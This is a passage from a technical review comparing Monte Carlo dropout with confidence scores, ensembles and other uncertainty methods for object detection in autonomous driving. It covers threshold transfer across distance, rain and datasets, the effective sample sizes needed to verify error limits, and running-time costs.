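Suppose three networks find a car with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth finds nothing. If the three pairs of boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then uₛ is 0.2 and uₑ is 0.4. But uₑ would also be 0.4 if all four networks gave the car a score of 0.6, even though they would agree perfectly. The existence indicator therefore mostly reflects low average confidence rather than disagreement between the networks.

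The test limits the share of accepted boxes that are false, which Patel and Jung calculate for each frame and then average over all frames. If one frame has ten accepted boxes, one of them false, and another has one accepted box, which is false, the average is (0.1 + 1)/2, or 0.55. Pooling all 11 boxes would give 0.18. Averaging by frame therefore gives more weight to false boxes in frames with few accepted boxes.

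They chose a threshold by starting with the strictest candidate and relaxing it step by step for as long as a statistical test showed, at an error probability of 5 percent, that the limit still held. They then applied this threshold unchanged to other conditions and used a second test to check whether the limit held there. The result was that it held, that it was exceeded, or that there was too little data to decide. They had fixed limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent in advance as targets, and limits of 5 and 10 percent for exploration.

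The comparisons covered near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets with their separate detectors. The boundary between near and far was the median detection distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. The table shows four transfers in which the new condition exceeded at least one of the limits.

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of false boxes before filtering |
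|---|---|---|---|
| near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 0.34 → 0.76 |
| near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 0.19 → 0.51 |
| clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 0.33 → 0.42 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 0.35 → 0.55 |

At long range, uncertainty separated false boxes from correct ones less well, and far more boxes were false to begin with. The increase in false boxes alone would have been a serious problem. For any threshold,

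false/correct after filtering = false/correct before filtering × (share of false boxes accepted / share of correct boxes accepted)

On KITTI, 34 percent of boxes were false at short range before filtering, compared with 76 percent at long range, so the ratio of false to correct boxes rose about sixfold. If a threshold accepted the same shares of false and correct boxes at both ranges, and 10 percent of the boxes it accepted at short range were false, about 41 percent would be false at long range. Some of the boxes counted as false may have been real cars that nobody annotated, but Patel and Jung did not measure how often this happened.

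AUROC did not fall in rain, but the average share of false boxes among the accepted ones rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17. The threshold chosen for a 10 percent limit accepted nearly the same shares of false and correct boxes in both conditions. AUROC does not reflect the increase because it does not depend on how common false boxes are.

The formula accounts for much of the rise. Before filtering, the ratio of false to correct boxes increased by 47 percent. When all frames are pooled, this should raise the share of false boxes after filtering from 0.12 to 0.17, which is what Patel and Jung found. The average over frames rose more steeply because a larger share of the false boxes was in frames with few accepted boxes. Monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

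The rain itself may not be the cause, because the rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. The weather labels do not distinguish falling rain from a wet road, and there were only 24 rainy daytime scenes.

The main problem between datasets was that the uncertainty values differed in scale. Correct boxes had a median spatial uncertainty of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold from nuScenes was far too high for KITTI. With the threshold for the 10 percent limit, the share of false boxes accepted rose from 8 to about 25 percent, even though the uncertainty ranked the boxes much better on KITTI. Because the detector changed along with the dataset, the test shows the danger of reusing a threshold for a different network, but it does not show the effect of moving the same car to another country.

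Only this transfer exceeded the 1 percent limit in all five random splits of the data. A few changes in distance exceeded it in some splits, but no change in weather exceeded it in any. At the 10 percent limit, transfers to long range and to rain failed in at least four of the five splits for at least one indicator.

Thresholds that met the 1 percent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections, and each correct detection they rejected is a car missing from the planning software's input. Most of this loss comes from the strict limit, not the transfer, because thresholds chosen and tested in the same condition typically kept no more than 33 percent.

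These percentages exclude cars the ensemble had already missed. Before any threshold, it found about 86 percent of the annotated cars on KITTI and 40 percent on nuScenes, where its networks had completed only about half of their planned training. Keeping 29 percent of the cars it found would leave roughly 25 and 12 percent of all annotated cars. A frame without accepted boxes counts as having no false boxes, so even a detector that reports nothing would meet the limit. Patel and Jung therefore call for a separate limit on missed objects.

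Confidence scores also become less reliable when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* tests corrections that adjust a detector's scores to match how often its boxes are right. The best standard correction for the camera detector PETR left an average gap between the two of 3.0 percentage points on normal nuScenes data and 7.4 points on data with simulated disturbances such as snow or excessive brightness. With the same correction, the lidar detector's gap grew from 1.9 to 7.1 points. These tests under changed conditions did not include dropout.

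### Frames are not independent evidence

Patel and Jung's tests had 240 outcomes, from eight transfers, two indicators, three limits and five random divisions of the data. (They could not select any threshold at the two strictest limits.) When they counted every frame as an independent observation, 168 outcomes were decisive, showing either that the limit held or that it was exceeded, but only five were decisive when they counted each recorded drive or scene once. All five showed that the 10 percent limit held on nuScenes.

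The smaller number is more reliable because consecutive frames are not independent. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, with annotated frames half a second apart, so most frames show the same cars as the previous frame, from almost the same position. If the detector mistakes a wall for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If N frames come in groups of m, and two frames from the same group have a correlation of r, they are worth about

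N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent frames. The rainy daytime scenes contain 968 frames, or about 40 per scene. If r were 0.5, they would be worth about 47 independent frames. Even if r were only 0.1, they would be worth about 196. Patel and Jung did not estimate this correlation, so these values are only illustrations.

The minimum sample for a given limit is easier to calculate. Suppose a threshold really produces errors in slightly more than 1 percent of independent units, where a unit is a frame or a drive. The probability that n units contain no error is then about 0.99ⁿ. To rule out such a threshold at an error probability of 5 percent, this must be no more than 0.05:

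0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

At least 299 error-free units are therefore necessary, or 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 percent. Dividing three by the limit gives the approximate minimum.

In practice, more than 299 units are needed. Patel and Jung's test in the new condition allows an error probability of only 2.5 percent in each direction, which raises the minimum to 368. Any observed error also raises the minimum. In a simple yes-or-no test at the 5 percent level, one unit with an error raises it from 299 to 473.

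The 150 nuScenes scenes and 45 KITTI drives in the study are far too few to establish a 1 percent limit. There are too few rainy scenes even for a 10 percent limit, which takes at least 29 error-free scenes to choose a threshold and 36 others to test it. Other collections of real bad-weather images are also small. Foggy Driving, for example, has only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*.

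Although the results are not decisive, the frame counts suggest that some of the thresholds are unsafe in rain or at long range. Patel and Jung had too few separate drives to say, with a known probability of error, whether the problem would appear in new drives.

### Which lessons apply to dropout

For any uncertainty measure, including dropout, a good AUROC in rain does not guarantee that a threshold set in clear weather still works, because the scale of the uncertainty may change. This is a particular risk with dropout, whose scale also depends on the dropout rate and on where in the network dropout is applied. Running 20 passes over 150 scenes is still a test on 150 scenes, because extra passes don't add independent evidence.

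A separate threshold for each condition could help, but the car would have to detect which condition applies. It can get the distance from the box, but it would need a sensor for rain or fog, and that sensor's errors would add to the risk. A single threshold that passes the test in every condition avoids this problem but rejects more correct boxes at short range.

Patel and Jung's values come from an ensemble and may not carry over to dropout. The AUROC that stayed stable in rain was for the existence indicator, which reflects average confidence and the number of networks that found the car, so it doesn't show whether mutual information or the variance between passes would also stay reliable. Rain could affect dropout uncertainty differently from ensemble uncertainty, and could even lower it by weakening activations. The results also don't cover pedestrians, cyclists or cameras.

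*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) comes closer to the missing experiment. It tests four versions of dropout on a dataset that includes real bad weather, simulated rain and fog, and unknown objects. But its networks receive cutouts from driving images instead of whole scenes. A network that gets a cutout around a pedestrian doesn't have to find the pedestrian first, so the experiment can't show how many road users a detector would miss in fog.

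A full test would run a detector trained with dropout on several hundred separate drives in each condition. It would keep the dropout rate and the threshold fixed, and count both missed road users and false boxes. Collecting and annotating that many bad-weather drives is expensive, but the same recordings could also be used to test ensembles and plain confidence scores.

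## Does Monte Carlo dropout tell more than the confidence score or other methods?

On camera images, Monte Carlo dropout separates false detections from correct ones better than the confidence score does. On KITTI, however, the gain is small, and some methods that need only one forward pass do slightly better. Dropout uncertainty predicts poorly how far off a box is. Dropout can slow a detector to two or three frames per second, although dropout near the output slows it much less.

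### Dropout against the confidence score

Riedlinger and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the camera detector YOLOv3 with dropout near its output and ran 30 passes per image on KITTI and on two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO. Some methods give one number per box and others give dozens, so they trained a small classifier for each method to predict from those numbers whether a box was correct. They measured each classifier's AUROC on other images.

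| Information about each box | Forward passes | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidence score | 1 | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.965 |
| scores for all classes | 1 | 0.938 | 0.829 | 0.971 |
| MetaDetect | 1 | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| gradients | 1 | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.976 |
| ensemble of five networks | 5 | 0.969 | 0.890 | 0.980 |

MetaDetect uses everything a single pass reports about a box, along with the overlapping boxes that duplicate removal deletes.

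Dropout separated correct from false detections better than the confidence score did on all three datasets. For a pair of KITTI detections, one correct and one false, the score ranks them in the wrong order 3.5 percent of the time and dropout 2.4 percent. But dropout also gave its classifier more inputs. Using the scores for all classes from a single pass closes about half of the gap on KITTI and Pascal VOC, but none of it on COCO. MetaDetect, which also uses a single pass, does better than dropout on KITTI and worse on Pascal VOC and COCO.

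The test included boxes with scores as low as 0.0001, which a car would normally ignore. These boxes are usually easy to recognize as false, so they tend to raise AUROC for every method. The AUROC values are therefore weak evidence of how well dropout separates true from false boxes among those a detector would report.

Monte Carlo dropout adds information to what a single pass already provides, but in one comparison it helped much less on driving images than on everyday photographs. In a 2021 version of their paper, Riedlinger and colleagues added dropout to MetaDetect, a single-pass method that includes the confidence score. On KITTI's driving images, MetaDetect alone left little room for improvement, and adding dropout raised AUROC from 0.9823 to 0.9837, or 8 percent fewer pairs in the wrong order. On the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC and COCO, the reduction was about 30 percent.

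KITTI may be unusually easy, and dropout could add more on varied roads. On BDD100K, however, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' tuned mixture gave dropout no weight. That mixture used dropout only for box position, so a classifier trained with all of dropout's outputs might still benefit from them.

### A gain in missed pedestrians

The 2021 version also contains some of the best evidence that dropout can help prevent missed detections on the road. Riedlinger and colleagues varied the threshold for accepting pedestrian boxes in 2,000 KITTI images with 1,152 annotated pedestrians. To miss no more than 50 pedestrians, they had to accept about 1,200 false boxes with the confidence score, but only 600 to 700 with dropout. At about 1,100 false boxes, the confidence score missed more than 50 pedestrians and dropout missed almost none.

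These counts probably leave out pedestrians for whom the detector produced no usable candidate box, because otherwise the number of misses could hardly approach zero. The published version labels the misses "meta false negatives", which suggests that they are correct boxes the threshold rejected. Dropout helped to choose among weak candidates but did not find pedestrians the network had overlooked entirely.

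Dropout's advantage also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false box. When both counted equally, the confidence score did best, with a minimum of about 350 total errors. Dropout was better only at low thresholds, where the detector accepts many false boxes to avoid missing people.

The same pattern appeared when Riedlinger and colleagues used the classifiers' outputs instead of the score to decide which boxes to report. MetaDetect raised mean average precision by about two percentage points, but dropout left it roughly unchanged. AUROC counts every pair of boxes equally, including those with scores near zero, while mean average precision depends most on the false boxes near the top of the ranking. Dropout may therefore be better at identifying real objects with low scores than ghost objects with high ones.

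### Uncertainty from the gradient

The gradient method asks how much the network would have to change to agree completely with its own prediction. In training, a network compares its output with the correct label, and the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each weight. No correct label is available on the road, so Riedlinger and colleagues use the prediction itself as the label:

g = ∇_W L(ŷ, y*)

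Here L is the training loss, ŷ is the network's output, and y* is that output turned into a definite answer, such as "car" with a probability of 1. A large gradient means the network would need a large adjustment to become certain.

For the weight that connects unit i to class c in a typical last layer, the gradient is

(p_c − y*_c) × hᵢ

where p_c is the predicted probability and hᵢ is the activation. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.95, the first factor is −0.05. At 0.60 it is −0.40, so with the same activations the gradient is eight times as large. A shadow that the network confidently classifies as a pedestrian has a small gradient, which is the same weakness that dropout has with ghosts that every pass repeats.

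All of a detector's boxes share the same weights, and if a single box served as the label for the whole image, the loss would penalize the network for every other object it had found. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore include in the loss only the candidates that overlap with the box and have the same class. They calculate gradients for two layers and three parts of the loss, then summarize each gradient with six numbers, including its mean and its length. For YOLOv3, this gives 36 numbers per box.

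In predictions of each box's IoU on KITTI, the confidence score accounted for 79 percent of the variation, dropout for 82 percent and the gradients for 85 percent. Dropout, the ensemble and MetaDetect together accounted for 87.8 percent. Adding the gradients raised this to 88.8 percent, so they contain a little information that the other methods lack.

How much any method can add to the confidence score depends on the detector. On KITTI, gradients raised AUROC from 0.965 to 0.992 for Faster R-CNN, but only from 0.987 to 0.993 for Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector. On COCO, Cascade R-CNN's confidence score reached 0.941 and gradients reached 0.940. The published comparison included dropout only for YOLOv3, so dropout's advantage over the score could be smaller in a stronger detector.

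### Box positions and crowded scenes

Dropout compares badly with methods that train the network to predict its own error. In their 2020 review, Feng and colleagues tested several versions of RetinaNet on BDD100K. Adding ten dropout passes to a version that already predicted a variance for each box coordinate lowered its mean average precision from 28.5 to 27.5 percent. It also lowered a combined score for how well the predicted uncertainties fit the real objects from 33.3 to 32.3 percent. An ensemble of five variance-predicting networks reached 29.2 percent mean average precision and roughly matched the single network on the combined score.

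The results were far worse when dropout was the only source of box uncertainty. Feng and colleagues scored the predicted positions by negative log likelihood, for which lower is better. The detector with predicted variances scored about 15, and the one with dropout alone scored about 2,807. For one coordinate, the score has the same formula as the training loss for predicted variances, apart from a constant. Without that constant, a box edge that is 5 pixels off scores about 2.1 if the standard deviation is also 5 pixels, but about 1,248 if the passes agree to within 0.1 pixels. The very high average suggests that many boxes barely moved between passes even though they were in the wrong place. Rescaling the variances, as Ledda and colleagues did, could greatly improve the score but not the ranking of the boxes.

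*Query2Uncertainty* found a similar problem in 3D detection on nuScenes, using the camera detector PETR and the lidar detector SECOND. The confidence error in the table is the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. The position error is the gap between how often the real position should fall within the predicted range and how often it does. It would be 50 if the real position never fell within the range. Both errors are in percentage points.

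| Method | Confidence error, PETR | Confidence error, SECOND | Position error, PETR | Position error, SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pass, predicted variance | 8.6 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| six dropout passes | 9.5 | 16.5 | 35.9 | 31.6 |
| ensemble of six | 9.1 | 16.0 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| one pass, corrected afterwards | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The last row uses part of the data to fit a correction for each class. Dropout and the ensemble had no such correction, so the fair comparison is with the first row. Dropout was slightly worse than the first row on confidence and much worse on position.

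The paper's explanation for the position error, that boxes are hard to group in crowded scenes, is not convincing. If the software merges the boxes of two cones a metre apart, their spread increases, which should make the position look more uncertain, but the paper's estimates were mostly overconfident. The passes may have agreed too closely, as in Feng and colleagues' test.

These measurements concern the size of the uncertainty, not whether ghosts rank as more uncertain than real objects. A program that combines several sensors needs the correct size because it weights each measurement according to its variance. If dropout produces a spread of 10 centimetres for a car whose position is off by a metre, the program will give the camera too much weight.

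*Query2Uncertainty* also proposes a more direct way to recognize unfamiliar objects in a single pass. PETR represents each possible object by 256 numbers. A separate model learns which combinations of these numbers are common among correct detections in the training data, and the correction lowers the confidence for rare ones. On data with simulated disturbances, this reduced PETR's confidence error only from 7.4 to 7.2 points. When the detector was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points. Neither test included dropout.

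### Skipping layers instead of units

Many modern networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input:

output = x + b × F(x)

Stochastic depth is a training technique that randomly skips whole blocks of a network. Müller and colleagues left the skipping on at prediction time and compared it with ordinary dropout and DropBlock. They used COCO, not driving data.

They measured how well uncertainty ranks errors by removing the most uncertain boxes first and tracking the share of correct boxes among those that remain. The ranking score is the average of this share over all stages of removal. If the uncertainty contains no information, the score equals the original share of correct boxes. For each combination, the table shows the best compromise they found between accuracy and ranking, with mean average precision first and the ranking score second.

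| Detector | Dropout | DropBlock | Layer skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270; 0.680 | 0.258; 0.653 | 0.266; 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.505; 0.668 | 0.473; 0.771 | 0.496; 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.484; 0.726 | 0.420; 0.813 | 0.463; 0.784 |

Dropout preserved the most accuracy in all three detectors but had a lower ranking score than layer skipping. Part of this difference may come from the confidence cut-off, which in Faster R-CNN was 0.40 for dropout and 0.50 for layer skipping. A higher cut-off leaves a larger share of correct boxes, so it can raise the ranking score even if the uncertainty is no more informative. In RT-DETRx, both methods had the same cut-off and layer skipping still ranked errors better, but it lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

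The position of the random layer often mattered more than the method. When only the last of the modified layers was random, the average ranking scores in RT-DETRx were 0.894 for dropout, 0.897 for DropBlock and 0.908 for layer skipping. Moving dropout to the first of these layers lowered its score to 0.822.

Fewer false detections do not necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. Earlier work had favoured DropBlock because it removed some wrong detections that ordinary dropout kept. Müller and colleagues also saw fewer false boxes with DropBlock in their example images, but it missed some real cars that the other two methods found. They attribute both effects to DropBlock being more conservative in reporting detections. The comparison did not include an ordinary single-pass score, so it does not show whether any of the three methods is worth the extra computation.

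### Changing the image or the network

Repeated runs may be more informative if they vary something other than the dropout mask. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, uses a recolouring filter. At the usual score cut-off of 0.25, the filter kept 3,186 of 3,349 correct boxes (95 percent) and reduced false boxes by 32 percent, from 938 to 640.

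That exchange may barely improve the detector overall. Under the F1 condition in the section on ghost objects, it helps only if the unfiltered detector missed fewer than about 1,840 objects. The detector must have missed at least 1,469, because it found that many more with a cut-off of 0.01.

The filter does better with the lower cut-off and the same uncertainty threshold, leaving 3,719 correct boxes and 685 false ones. That is 370 more correct boxes and 253 fewer false ones than the ordinary score gives at a cut-off of 0.25. Changing the score cut-off alone could not both add correct boxes and remove false ones, so recolouring adds information to the score, at least on these test images. The experiment did not test dropout as a filter, so it does not show whether dropout or recolouring works better.

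The separately trained networks in an ensemble can also disagree in ways that dropout passes do not. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* studies networks that drive the car rather than object detectors. There, replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation between uncertainty-weighted errors and driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the best existing measure.

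The comparison covered 82 models. If they were all independent, a correlation of 0.69 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.79. The true interval is wider because many of the models were saved from different stages of the same training run. Some were copies with 10 to 30 percent dropout switched on while driving, which could worsen their driving and increase their measured uncertainty.

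The uncertainty may also have reflected difficult traffic situations more than the weaknesses of each model. When the researchers applied one model's dropout uncertainties to all the others, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long they had trained that model. A model's own dropout uncertainty was therefore not clearly more useful than another model's.

### Time and memory

Running time depends heavily on where the dropout is placed. Feng and colleagues' RetinaNet processed 22 images per second without uncertainty estimates and 15 with predicted variances. With ten dropout passes it processed 2.2 to 2.6, slower than the ensemble of five networks at 3.4 to 6.1. At 2.6 images per second, a car driving at 50 km/h travels more than five metres between results.

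Riedlinger and colleagues achieved much higher speeds with dropout near the end of YOLOv3, processing one image at a time on an Nvidia Quadro P6000 graphics card.

| Method | Images per second | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| confidence score only | 43.5 | 23 ms |
| gradients of the last layer | 34.8 | 29 ms |
| 30 dropout passes in parallel | 31.5 | 32 ms |
| five networks in sequence | 9.2 | 109 ms |

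The 30 passes added only 9 milliseconds because the early layers run only once and the graphics card can process the 30 versions of the later layers together. Running the whole network 30 times in sequence would take about 0.7 seconds. However, dropout near the output leaves out uncertainty from the early layers.

Another way to save time is to calculate the effect of dropout without sampling. If the activations in one layer have covariance matrix Σ, a following linear layer with weights W turns it into

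WΣWᵀ

Instead of running repeated dropout passes, the software can carry the variance through the network in a single pass, using an approximation for nonlinear layers. Feng and colleagues call this error propagation. It is much faster, but because it approximates the same variance, it will not reveal errors on which all the dropout passes would agree.

Newer alternatives are not always faster. The recolouring filter reruns the detector on altered images, so it ran at five images per second with the largest version of YOLOv8 on an Nvidia L4. The density model in *Query2Uncertainty* takes about 9 milliseconds for 300 possible objects on a more powerful Nvidia A100, and a simpler version takes 0.6 milliseconds with nearly the same results.

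Dropout needs less training and storage than an ensemble. A detector with 60 million four-byte weights takes up 240 megabytes, so an ensemble of five takes up 1.2 gigabytes and needs five training runs. Dropout needs one copy and one training run, although running its passes in parallel uses more working memory. Unlike a predicted variance, dropout also needs no new outputs or loss function.

Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining if the detector was already trained with dropout layers, but many detectors don't have them. Riedlinger and colleagues added the layers and trained their detectors from scratch. Müller and colleagues saved computation with YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx by updating only the modified layers, for 20 rounds of training. The gradient method needs no dropout layers, but it needs annotated images to train the classifier that takes its numbers as input.

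Speed matters less when a manufacturer searches recorded drives for images that people should annotate next. A data centre can take several seconds per image, which is long enough to run either dropout in the early layers or an ensemble. Dropout would still be easier to maintain, since each new version of the detector would need one training run instead of five.
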